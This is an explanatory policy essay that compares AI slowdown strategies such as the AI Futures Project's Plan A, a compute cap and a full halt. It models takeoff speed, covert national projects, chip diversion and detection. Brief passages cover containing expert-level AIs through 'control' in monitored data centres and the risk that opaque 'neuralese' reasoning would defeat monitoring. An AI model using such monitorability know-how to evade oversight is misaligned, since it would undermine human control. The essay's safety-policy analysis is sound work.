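# How the choice of AI development strategy depends on assumed takeoff speed and pause length

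## The strategies and the two assumptions behind them

Governments that agree to slow AI development have to decide how AI may improve during the agreement, and how long everyone will pause at a chosen level of ability before anyone goes further. Developers improve AI mainly by using more computing power, which in practice means more specialised chips, or by finding better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. An agreement can allow either method or prohibit both.

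The most important signatories are the United States and China, whose companies lead the field and whose governments do not trust each other. Interest in such an agreement grew in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded to that letter by proposing domestic rules. The group, which Semafor says is headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants above all to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It expects an unchecked race to end either with humans losing control of their AIs or with a few people holding unprecedented power.

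How well a given agreement would work depends heavily on the assumed speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Once AIs can do the research that produces better AIs, each generation can speed up the next. Takeoff speed is described by how long this period would last if nobody restrained it, as in a "one-year takeoff". Nobody has observed a takeoff, and the people who model it say they are highly uncertain. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project assumes a year and a half between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts. Thomas Larsen, one of its researchers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

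The other assumption concerns pause length, the total time an agreement delays superintelligence. Part of that time is a holding period. The parties agree on a milestone, a capability level at which further progress stops, and the holding period lasts from when AI reaches the milestone until the parties allow anyone to go past it. Governments can only partly choose the pause length, because they can write an end date into a treaty, but politics determines whether the treaty lasts until then.

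### Plan A as a running example

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They present it as a year-by-year story but call it primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but the story describes what they think would happen if governments did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of *AI 2040*'s text, adds that the story gives the United States unusual foresight, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by cheating.

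In the scenario described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China strike their deal in 2029. New training runs stop while the two sides negotiate, then resume under joint rules. From the early 2030s, AI becomes more capable again, up to a limit that both governments raise at the same rate. Around 2035 it reaches the level of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning systems that match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability stays at that level until 2040, when superintelligence follows. In the AI Futures Project's scenario without the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030.

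Plan A therefore has a pause length of ten years, about half of which is a holding period. The hold comes when an unrestrained takeoff would be moving fastest. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which only two months separate TED-AI from superintelligence in the scenario's default trajectory. The agreement stretches those two months to roughly five years.

The reason to pause at that level is that AIs as able as top experts could do an enormous amount of research on how to make their successors safe, and might still be weak enough for people to contain. Astral Codex Ten relies mainly on "control" for safety, meaning that the AIs work inside heavily secured data centres under constant monitoring, which would not contain a superintelligence. Both the level and the length of the pause could change. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a sceptic doubted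 that anyone could control AIs this capable. A reply conceded that the world would have to pause at a lower level if control fails, and that the same story would stretch over more years if safety research takes longer. Astral Codex Ten says that superintelligence arrives so soon after 2040 only for narrative flow, and would be delayed until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advised it.

### Five strategies

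*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. Plans D and S are at opposite extremes in how much they restrain AI development, and critics of Plan A have proposed other arrangements between them.

Under **unrestrained racing (Plan D)**, companies keep adding chips and improving algorithms as fast as they can, so takeoff runs at full speed and the pause length is zero. *AI 2040* does not expect the winner of such a race to have much of a lead, or to give up any of it for safety.

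Under Plan A, the compute route, capability rises mainly through more chips while governments restrain algorithmic progress. The plan relies on chips because inspectors can count and guard them, whereas algorithms are information and leak. Analysts usually measure the stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that this stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. Chip production therefore continues through the holding period, when capability is supposed to stay constant. Algorithms also continue to improve under the plan. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, assumes that half of the capability gained would still come from algorithms and data.

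Davidson's alternative does the reverse. It would ban new computing capacity and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. A contributor to the scenario, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, favours a version called "Plan A*" and thinks that heavy limits on chips alone could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. A secret project could copy the algorithms, so Davidson would steer research towards scale-dependent ones, which bring larger gains with more compute and are less useful to a project with few chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that, for training runs held at a small fixed size, algorithmic efficiency has doubled about every 13 months, against 8 months in an earlier estimate that did not separate scale-dependent improvements from others.

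Under a **uniform compute cap**, everyone faces the same hard limit on computing power. Safety research gets no exemption because regulators can't reliably distinguish it from research that makes AI more capable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats this as the naive form of a slowdown. Like the algorithm route, it limits chips, but nobody steers which algorithms developers pursue or decides at what level of capability the extra time should fall. The lack of control over timing is a serious drawback if the AI Futures Project is right about a similar rule, which would limit AI research to a constant percentage of a company's compute. The group thinks most of the time gained under that rule would come while AIs are still fairly weak. It would rather have the time late in takeoff, when haste is more dangerous and AIs can help with safety work. *How should you slow down AI progress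 if it becomes necessary*, however, recommends a hard limit on companies' total research compute as the first of several layered restrictions.

Under a **full halt (Plan S, for "shut it all down")**, frontier capability stops rising by either route. The milestone is in effect whatever level AI has reached when the halt begins, and nearly the whole pause is a holding period. A halt need not be permanent. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes *AI 2040* as favoring versions that stop progress first and resume it after several years of planning. Stricter versions would dismantle the chip industry.

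### Three ways to fail

Every strategy that involves waiting is vulnerable to covert projects, which are secret efforts, usually by a state, to build AI beyond what the agreement allows. Such a project would run on chips that inspectors had missed, so it would start far behind and need time to catch up. It defeats the agreement if it reaches superintelligence first, or if it comes close enough that the other parties feel forced to drop their limits and race. Takeoff speed determines how quickly a small hidden project could get the rest of the way to superintelligence.

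The agreement can also fail without any cheating. In a deal breakdown, it collapses or decays and the parties go back to racing. Astral Codex Ten cites two precedents from arms control. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before the last of them lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips built during the slowdown would remain after a breakdown and make the resumed takeoff faster. This stockpile is the compute overhang, which Davidson calls "dry tinder", and it affects the compute route most.

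Finally, an agreement can last its full term, with no secret rival, and still fail because nobody used the time to make AI safer. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the danger far more than a badly run ten-year one. One reason it gives is that capable AIs can do safety research much faster than people can, so a pause at a low level of capability gives up most of the research that could be done. Another is that the research must concern the right kind of system. Had the world paused to study AI safety before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, it might have had to discard most of the results.

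The same essay gives great weight to what it calls the safety tax, the extra compute or lost performance that comes with using a safer but less efficient method. Many current models reason in written steps, which people can check for signs of bad intent. A model that reasoned in internal numerical states, sometimes called "neuralese", might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. Companies in a race have reason to switch, but parties to a verified agreement could ban the switch and make up the lost performance with more chips. A slowdown in which nobody uses safer but less efficient methods gives up one of its main advantages. It may also leave the world worse off than before, with the political will for a pause used up and a larger stock of chips available.

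Guarding against one of these failures can make another more likely. More years at the milestone allow more safety research, but they give a covert project more time to catch up and the treaty more time to weaken. More chips make safer methods feasible but add to the overhang. Because a strategy that looks best against one danger can look poor against another, it is hard to choose among the five on general principles.

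### What makes a ranking robust

We rank the strategies by how likely each is to bring the world safely through the arrival of superintelligence. The ranking is robust if the order stays the same when the assumptions change within a plausible range, even if the estimates themselves change a lot. For example, a faster takeoff might lower every strategy's estimated chance of success without changing their order.

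Suppose the compute route ranks above a full halt when takeoff lasts one year and the pause lasts ten. To test that ranking, one would repeat the comparison with a takeoff of two months or five years, and with a pause of five or thirty years. If the halt ranks higher somewhere in that range, the useful result is the point where the order changes, because a government can then ask which side of that point the real world is likely to be on. A government choosing a policy needs to know whether the top strategy stays first under different assumptions, but it can accept some doubt about which strategies come third and fourth.

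Takeoff speed and pause length cannot always be varied separately. On the compute route, a longer pause means more chips, and more chips mean a faster takeoff if the deal then breaks down. A comparison that lengthened the pause but held takeoff speed fixed would make that route look better than it is.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reproduces the plan's own advice on choosing between Plan A and a full halt. The advice is to prefer a full halt to the extent that the deal looks stable and early capability gains would do little for safety or would themselves be dangerous, and to prefer Plan A if the deal is fragile and early gains are both safe and useful. Davidson thinks the choice between chips and algorithms depends on how stable a slowdown would be with so much spare compute in the world, and he leans only tentatively towards starting with algorithms.

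According to the same summary, Larsen thinks the case for building more data centres depends on three conditions. Covert projects must be a serious enough concern to justify rapid scaling, inspectors must be able to verify what happens in the data centres, and the parties must be able to trust that the data centres will be destroyed if the deal collapses. If any of these conditions fails, so does the argument for the expansion in computing power that the compute route relies on.

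## How computing power and algorithms set takeoff speed

Forecasters combine chips and algorithms into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability each operation yields compared with an earlier date. A company that doubles its operations and finds algorithms that need half as many for the same result quadruples its effective compute.

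Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy traces growth in effective compute to better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. Forecasts built this way are sensitive to the assumed growth rate. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later update of Davidson's model, raised that rate from 2.5-fold a year to about twelvefold. This and one other change moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to around 2030.

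Chip factories take years to build, but takeoff could happen without any new chips. Once AI does the research on algorithms, a better algorithm makes the AI researchers more capable or lets a company run more of them on the same chips, so they find the next improvement sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, written for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on this kind of takeoff and considers improvement over months to years.

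### The growth equation

The research group Forethought published a model of this loop by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* It starts when a company first has AI that can fully automate its research, and it holds the company's chips constant from then on. Three equations describe what happens next:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

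L = dS

- S is the level of software, and Ṡ is the rate at which it improves. "Software" covers algorithms, training data and everything else that raises ability without more chips. S doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.
- R is the total research input.
- L is cognitive labour, the thinking that goes into research. It grows in proportion to S because AIs do all the work.
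- C is the compute available for experiments.
- α is the weight of labour relative to compute. The median estimate is 0.5.
- λ captures the diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel. The median is 0.6.
- β captures how much harder new improvements are to find as software gets better. The median is 0.25.
- a, b, c and d are constants that match the equations to the growth rate at the start.

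Combining the three equations gives a software growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β) · C^(λ(1−α)). Davidson and Houlden call the ratio λα/β the returns to research, r. With C constant, the growth rate rises as software improves if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant and software grows exponentially. At the median values, r is 1.2, and each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before.

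The value of r is hard to estimate because the best data come from an older field, computer vision. The research group Epoch AI found that training efficiency in that field doubled about 1.4 times whenever research effort doubled. Davidson and Houlden raise that figure to 4 because better training also produces more capable models and because techniques applied after training add further gains. They then lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer move to larger scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because software would be nearer its limits by 2030. Most of these steps rest on judgement, and the final range is 0.4 to 3.6.

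The model also needs a starting speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. Under their equation, this speeds up software progress only 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up 2.8-fold, because they get in each other's way, and thinking 30 times faster speeds it up another 5.5-fold, because experimental compute has not grown. Other methods, including small surveys of AI researchers, gave figures from 5 to 28 for AI of roughly this ability. The model uses 2 to 32, with a median of 8. If software now doubles every three months, as they assume, the first doubling at the median would take about 11 days.

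Software can't improve forever, so r falls to zero as software approaches a ceiling. The ceiling lies 6 to 16 years of progress away, where a year of progress is the amount AI has recently gained per year from chips and algorithms combined. Davidson and Houlden ran the model repeatedly with values drawn at random from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress happens within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years does. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months were about 40% and 10%.

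They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact figures. The number of chips would probably keep growing, which would make progress faster than the model predicts. But less capable AIs would already have found the easiest improvements, which would slow progress. A version of the model that introduces automation gradually gives much the same result.

The length of a takeoff depends on how many years' worth of progress separate automated research from superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden's rough reading of *AI 2027* suggests ten. The median forecast in *AI 2027* allows eight months for the first six years' worth, which produces an AI researcher far better than any human, and five more months to reach superintelligence in every field. The AI Futures Project made this forecast differently, by estimating how long humans alone would need for each step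 and how much AI would shorten that time. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance to a takeoff faster than those 13 months, so a one-year takeoff is towards the fast end of their range.

### Ten times the compute, five times the speed

All of this assumes a constant stock of chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes takeoff about five times faster, so a hundredfold rise would make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5) and a 10,000-fold rise about 600 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). Davidson applies this estimate to Plan A, under which the chip stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and about 10,000-fold by 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then last two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

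Davidson and Houlden's growth equation can be used to check the AI Futures Project's rule, although they don't use it this way. In the equation, speed scales with C^(λ(1−α)), where C is experimental compute. At the median values this is C^0.3, so ten times the compute only doubles the speed. If a company could also use the extra chips to run more AI researchers, so that labour grew in proportion to compute, the exponent would rise to 0.6 and ten times the compute would make takeoff four times as fast. The AI Futures Project's rule corresponds to an exponent of 0.7.

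The table shows how long a one-year takeoff would last under each assumption.

| Compute | Five-times rule | Equation: more experiments and more AI researchers | Equation: more experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 10,000 times | 14 hours | 35 hours | 3 weeks |

The middle column is the more realistic use of the equation, because nothing would stop a racing company from running more AI researchers. Its figures are close to the AI Futures Project's. It also leaves out the larger and more capable models that extra chips could train, which would shorten takeoff further. The rule therefore looks reasonable for one or two tenfold steps. At four steps, a small error in the exponent changes the answer severalfold, and no one has data from that far out.

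Taking compute away from research should slow it down in the same way. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving companies' compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would slow research by a factor of about 2.8 if the five-times rule applied. By their own rough estimate, a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

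### Serial time and scarce compute

Some research takes time that more chips cannot shorten. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, any experiment that depends on that result has to wait, however many chips are idle. Companies also have to train each new model before it can help with research.

Suppose steps that nobody can shorten make up 2% of a one-year takeoff, or about a week. With 100 times the compute, takeoff would last three weeks instead of two. With 10,000 times the compute, it would last eight days instead of 14 hours. The objection therefore rules out a takeoff of less than a day, unless AIs find ways round nearly every delay. It weakens the two-week estimate much less. For takeoff to last at least two months whatever the compute, such steps would have to make up about a sixth of the original year.

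AIs could shorten some experiments by making them smaller, and some training by choosing algorithms that train faster but produce less capable models. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of faster training by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. If software previously had to double five times before the pace doubled, it now had to double six times, with the extra doubling spent on faster training. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed. However, the test held chips constant, and few of its runs would have come close to a speed-up of several hundred times.

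Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* discusses a different objection, that chips rather than ideas limit AI progress. Sceptics expect AI to improve only as fast as the world can build chip factories, which would spread takeoff over decades. The reply is that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently, and about half of the gains since 2020 came from this efficiency. The sceptics answer that researchers need chips to find out which new algorithms work.

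Davidson and Houlden's model includes only a mild compute bottleneck, because it assumes that more labour can always make up for scarce compute, with diminishing returns. If labour is a poorer substitute, progress would reach a maximum speed that more labour could not raise. The evidence is thin. *AI 2027* asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, and they expected progress to be about 40% slower, which suggests a fairly weak bottleneck. But this may not hold for adding 900 times the labour, which is a very different change from losing nine-tenths of the compute.

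The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength were the same as r, r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. He still expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong.

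Scarce compute slows takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, but it also makes additional chips more valuable. In the equation, if the weight of labour, α, falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, r drops from 1.2 to about 0.5, so progress fades instead of accelerating. But ten times the experimental compute then triples the speed of progress instead of doubling it. Someone who expects a slow takeoff because chips are scarce therefore has more reason to worry about what happens once chips are plentiful.

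### Algorithms that need scale

Researchers measure the gain from a new algorithm by how many times more compute the old one would need to match its results. A 2025 MIT paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this number often depends on the size of the training run.

According to Forethought, the largest such gain came from the transformer. The MIT team compared it with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The LSTM would have needed 6 times as much compute to match the transformer in runs of 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale of the original 2017 transformer gave a gain of about 91 times. A better rule for balancing model size against training data made no difference at 10^20 operations but gave a gain of tenfold or more in the largest runs. A group of smaller refinements should have multiplied to a gain of 3.5 times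 but together gave only 1.3 times.

For training runs that grew as they did in reality, efficiency rose an estimated 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With runs held at 10^18 operations, it rose only an estimated 155-fold, which gives the 13-month doubling time already mentioned. Even that slower progress came almost entirely from the transformer.

These figures cover only how well models predict text during their initial training. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has measured those gains in the same way. Forethought thinks they probably depend on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes.

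This suggests that takeoff on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than past progress implies, though Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for much of the difference when they cut r from 3 to 1.7. They based the cut on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of ability, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's estimate. The MIT figures of 13 and 7 months imply almost the same cut and would leave the final estimate of r at about 1.1 instead of 1.2. That is only slightly above 1. A fixed-compute doubling time of more than about 15 months would put r below 1, and without the transformer the doubling time would be far longer.

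Scale-dependence can also point towards a faster takeoff. If each increase in compute makes new algorithms worthwhile, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at untried scales. Forethought notes that Plan A would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. If a takeoff began at that scale, researchers might find many algorithms that are useless or go unnoticed at today's scale. Good ideas would also be easier to recognise, because an algorithm that beats its rivals a hundredfold stands out even when poorly implemented. On balance, the MIT results suggest a slower takeoff with today's chips, but they are weak evidence about one with a million times the compute.

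### How much AI speeds up research now

According to company data, AI was doing much more AI research by late 2026 than at the start of the year. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

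Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

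These results are compatible because the share of work AI does is not the same as how much it speeds up the whole project. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The large speed-ups in Davidson and Houlden's model come when AI does everything and no stage has to wait for humans. Present figures are therefore better evidence of how soon takeoff might start than of how long it would last.

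Observers disagree about the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the length of task AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October than *AI 2027* had predicted. He thinks benchmarks mislead because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz holds a similar view, and in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

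### Three cases for takeoff

Three cases cover most of the disagreement. In the slow case, takeoff lasts about five years, so AI advances at roughly twice its recent pace. One would expect this if r is below 1, if scarce compute holds AI researchers back, or if Naam is right that the loop is weak. Davidson and Houlden's results give this case considerable weight, with about a 40% chance that no single year contains three years of progress. In that event, ten years' worth would take more than three years.

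In the one-year case, AI advances about ten times as fast as it has recently. Davidson and Houlden give roughly a 20% chance to a takeoff at least this fast, assuming the number of chips stays constant. Davidson's earlier model let chips and spending grow, and it predicted a faster takeoff. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his best guess was that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year unless humanity chose to slow down.

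In the few-week case, takeoff lasts about three weeks. This is unlikely with today's chips, since Davidson and Houlden give only about a 10% chance of ten years of progress happening in four months. But a takeoff that would otherwise last a year would take three weeks if it started with about 100 times the compute, even allowing a week for steps that more chips can't shorten. Governments' choice of strategy can therefore change which case the world is in, and a compute route that began in the one-year case would be in the few-week case within a few years if the agreement failed.

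All three cases describe the abilities of AI systems, but the rest of the economy may change more slowly. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries and robotics, because "superintelligence" is so hard to define. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but think those systems will take a long time to transform the physical world. Someone with that view could accept that AI abilities might take off within a few weeks and still expect factories and armies to take years to change much.

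## How takeoff speed changes the danger from covert projects

A covert project would have to go through takeoff by itself, with far fewer chips than the leading companies had before the agreement. The shortage would slow it down, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The agreement is safe if this slower takeoff would outlast the pause, or if someone finds the project first. With a tenfold slowdown, a five-year takeoff would last 50 years, and hardly any project could stay secret that long. A three-week takeoff would last only seven months.

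The danger from a covert project therefore depends on takeoff speed, how many chips the project has, how much it learns from legal developers, how advanced AI already is when the agreement begins, and how likely someone is to find the project each year.

### Diverted chips

The most specific estimate comes from the AI Futures Project and concerns China. The group assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out Plan A's inspections. It estimates that China could then hold about 0.5% of the world's AI compute when the deal begins (the median, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4%) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. One of the plan's co-authors thinks an American project could hide a similar share, though the group has studied that possibility less closely.

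In the branch of Plan A's story where China cheats, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e, according to the AI Futures Project. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research and development. The secret project therefore has 0.25% of the world's chips, which is half the median estimate, but about 0.5% of the compute used for research.

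Smugglers have already moved that many chips past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. But export controls are easier to evade than inspectors with access to Chinese data centres, and smuggled chips would help a covert project only if it could gather them and keep them out of the inspectors' inventory.

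*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, bases its estimate on production figures instead. Of 20.2 million chips produced, analysts can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and they could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is 5% of the total, ten times the AI Futures Project's median share. The largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller, because the limit assumes that one project holds every missing chip. Still, enforcing an agreement that began with today's records would take a lot of searching. According to the survey, a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal but can't be ruled out with full confidence.

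Ordinary phones and computers are not a realistic substitute for AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, says that the largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. The essay cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could use in secret.

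A covert project on smuggled chips probably couldn't keep pace with the legal ones, as Rodriguez and Cox conclude in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. But the legal projects stop at the milestone for about five years, so a slower covert project would still overtake them if it passed the milestone in that time.

### Leaked algorithms and models

A covert project could also copy legal developers' algorithms and training data, or steal a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the finished model). Stolen weights would give the project the result of a huge training run even if it lacked the chips to do one itself.

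Plan A favours "total research transparency", under which companies publish their training code and algorithms but keep their weights secret. Outsiders could then check whether each company's work is safe. Under "filtered transparency", a more cautious alternative, a small group of auditors and researchers would see everything while cut off from the outside world, and would pass on only the safety information both governments had agreed to release. Under "algorithmic security", the group would pass on almost nothing.

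*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates, for each arrangement, how much of all AI progress a covert project could obtain and use, and how much information relevant to safety decisions would reach the wider world.

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
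| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A leak of algorithms gives away part of one half, and a leak of weights gives away part of the other. Under total research transparency, half of 67% is 33.5% and half of 10% is 5%, which makes about 38%. (The essay labels the algorithm figures as the share "defended", but its totals come out right only if they are the share that leaks.)

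Even with all research public, the covert project can't use a third of the progress in algorithms and data, presumably because some advances need a great deal of compute, depend on particular hardware, or consist of huge collections of training tasks that are hard to copy. The total share of progress that leaks is sensitive to how much is assumed to come from algorithms and data. If they supplied three-quarters of progress instead of half, 53% would leak with all research public.

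The figures for weights need more caution, because a thief who takes a model's weights gets all of its ability. A 10% leak is better understood as roughly a one-in-ten chance that the best legal model is stolen. The 38% is then an average of two quite different situations. The project most likely gets a little less than 38%, but it could instead have everything that legal developers have achieved.

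A covert project could also try to use legal AIs without stealing them. Once AI reaches the milestone, systems as good as top human experts would be sold around the world, and the project could use them for its research. The AI Futures Project expects that monitoring how customers use these systems would make this very hard to do undetected.

### The starting point

An early agreement leaves a covert project with more work to do. In the scenario, the deal comes about a year before AI would have fully automated coding. A member of the AI Futures Project thinks the danger from covert projects looks small at that point and would be smaller if the deal came earlier. They would be much more worrying if AI had already automated coding by the time of the deal.

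The danger from a covert project depends mainly on how much longer the leading companies would have needed to finish takeoff if the agreement had not stopped them. If governments stop a one-year takeoff after nine months, a covert project has to cover only the last three months, which puts it in the same position as at the start of a three-month takeoff.

A covert Chinese project could probably start from a more advanced position than Chinese companies held at the signing, because Plan A, as the AI Futures Project describes it, lets dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that China would be unlikely to accept a deal that kept it a year behind. An American lead at the signing would therefore give little protection later.

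### The chance of detection

Several kinds of evidence could expose a covert project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries are complying with research limits. Some are meant to find secret projects, while others monitor declared organisations and chips or slow the spread of dangerous technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a large project has to buy chips, raw materials and data-centre parts, and intelligence agencies could begin looking for such purchases within a year. It adds that only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills for frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture, so governments could check that none of them had gone to work on a secret national project. *How to Catch a GPU* also suggests rewarding whistleblowers.

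The chance that all this works in a given year is much harder to estimate. One sceptic in the discussion under the announcement thought it more than 70% likely that spies would uncover a covert project if the great powers had dismantled their chip industries. If a 70% chance is spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 11% a year. This is one person's guess about a stricter agreement than Plan A, but it shows why time matters. At that rate, a project has a 66% chance of staying hidden for three and a half years, a 30% chance for ten years, and less than a 1% chance for forty. In a faster takeoff, the project finishes sooner, so investigators have fewer years to find it.

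The real chance of detection would vary from year to year. A project may be easiest to find while it is gathering chips, and one that gets through that stage may be hidden well enough to last. But detection methods should improve over time.

Governments would also have to respond in time after finding the project. An article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks describes a joint secretariat that would compare records of chip use with inventories and request access when the evidence suggested a violation. The parties would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. The article raises the question of whether detection would come soon enough to be useful, which depends on takeoff speed. If the project needed another thirty years, governments could argue for a year over access to a suspicious site and still have time to act, but the same delay could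 cause the agreement to fail if the project needed only one year.

The sceptic doubted that either the United States or China would attempt a covert project, since governments willing to sign a deal to limit AI would be afraid of AI themselves. Someone replied that in simple two-player models, each side still gains by building AI slightly more powerful than the agreed level. More fear would lower that level but not remove the incentive to exceed it. The sceptic answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

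### How long a covert takeoff would last

The following calculation is a simple illustration, not the AI Futures Project's own model. It uses the five-times rule, under which the speed of takeoff grows as compute to the power 0.7. The length of a covert takeoff is then:

covert takeoff = unrestrained takeoff × (1 / share of compute)^0.7

A project with 0.5% of the frontier's research compute has 200 times less compute, so its takeoff would take about 41 times as long (200^0.7 ≈ 41). A one-year takeoff would take the project about 40 years, and a one-month takeoff would take it about 3.4 years. The project could finish during a ten-year pause only if an unrestrained takeoff would last less than about three months.

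Leaked or published research reduces the work a covert project has to do. Suppose the project gets 38% of the necessary progress from others, as under total research transparency. It then needs 25 years to complete a one-year takeoff, instead of 40. The threshold rises to 4.7 months, compared with 3.9 months under filtered transparency and 3.2 months under algorithmic security. Publishing all research rather than almost none therefore raises the threshold by only about six weeks. If these figures are roughly right, transparency adds little danger from covert projects unless takeoff would last between 3.2 and 4.7 months.

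This treatment is crude, because the project can't copy research before someone has done it. No legal developer goes beyond the milestone, so the project has no research to copy for the final stretch to superintelligence. In the scenario, an unrestrained race would cover that stretch in two months, so a project working 41 times more slowly would need almost seven years. Even if it stole the weights of a TED-AI system on the first day of a five-year holding period, it would finish too late, though not by much.

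The number of chips matters more than the leaks. A project with the median estimate of 0.5% of all the world's chips, rather than 0.5% of research chips, would have about 1% of research compute if it used them all for research. It would work 25 times more slowly than the frontier, and the threshold would be almost five months.

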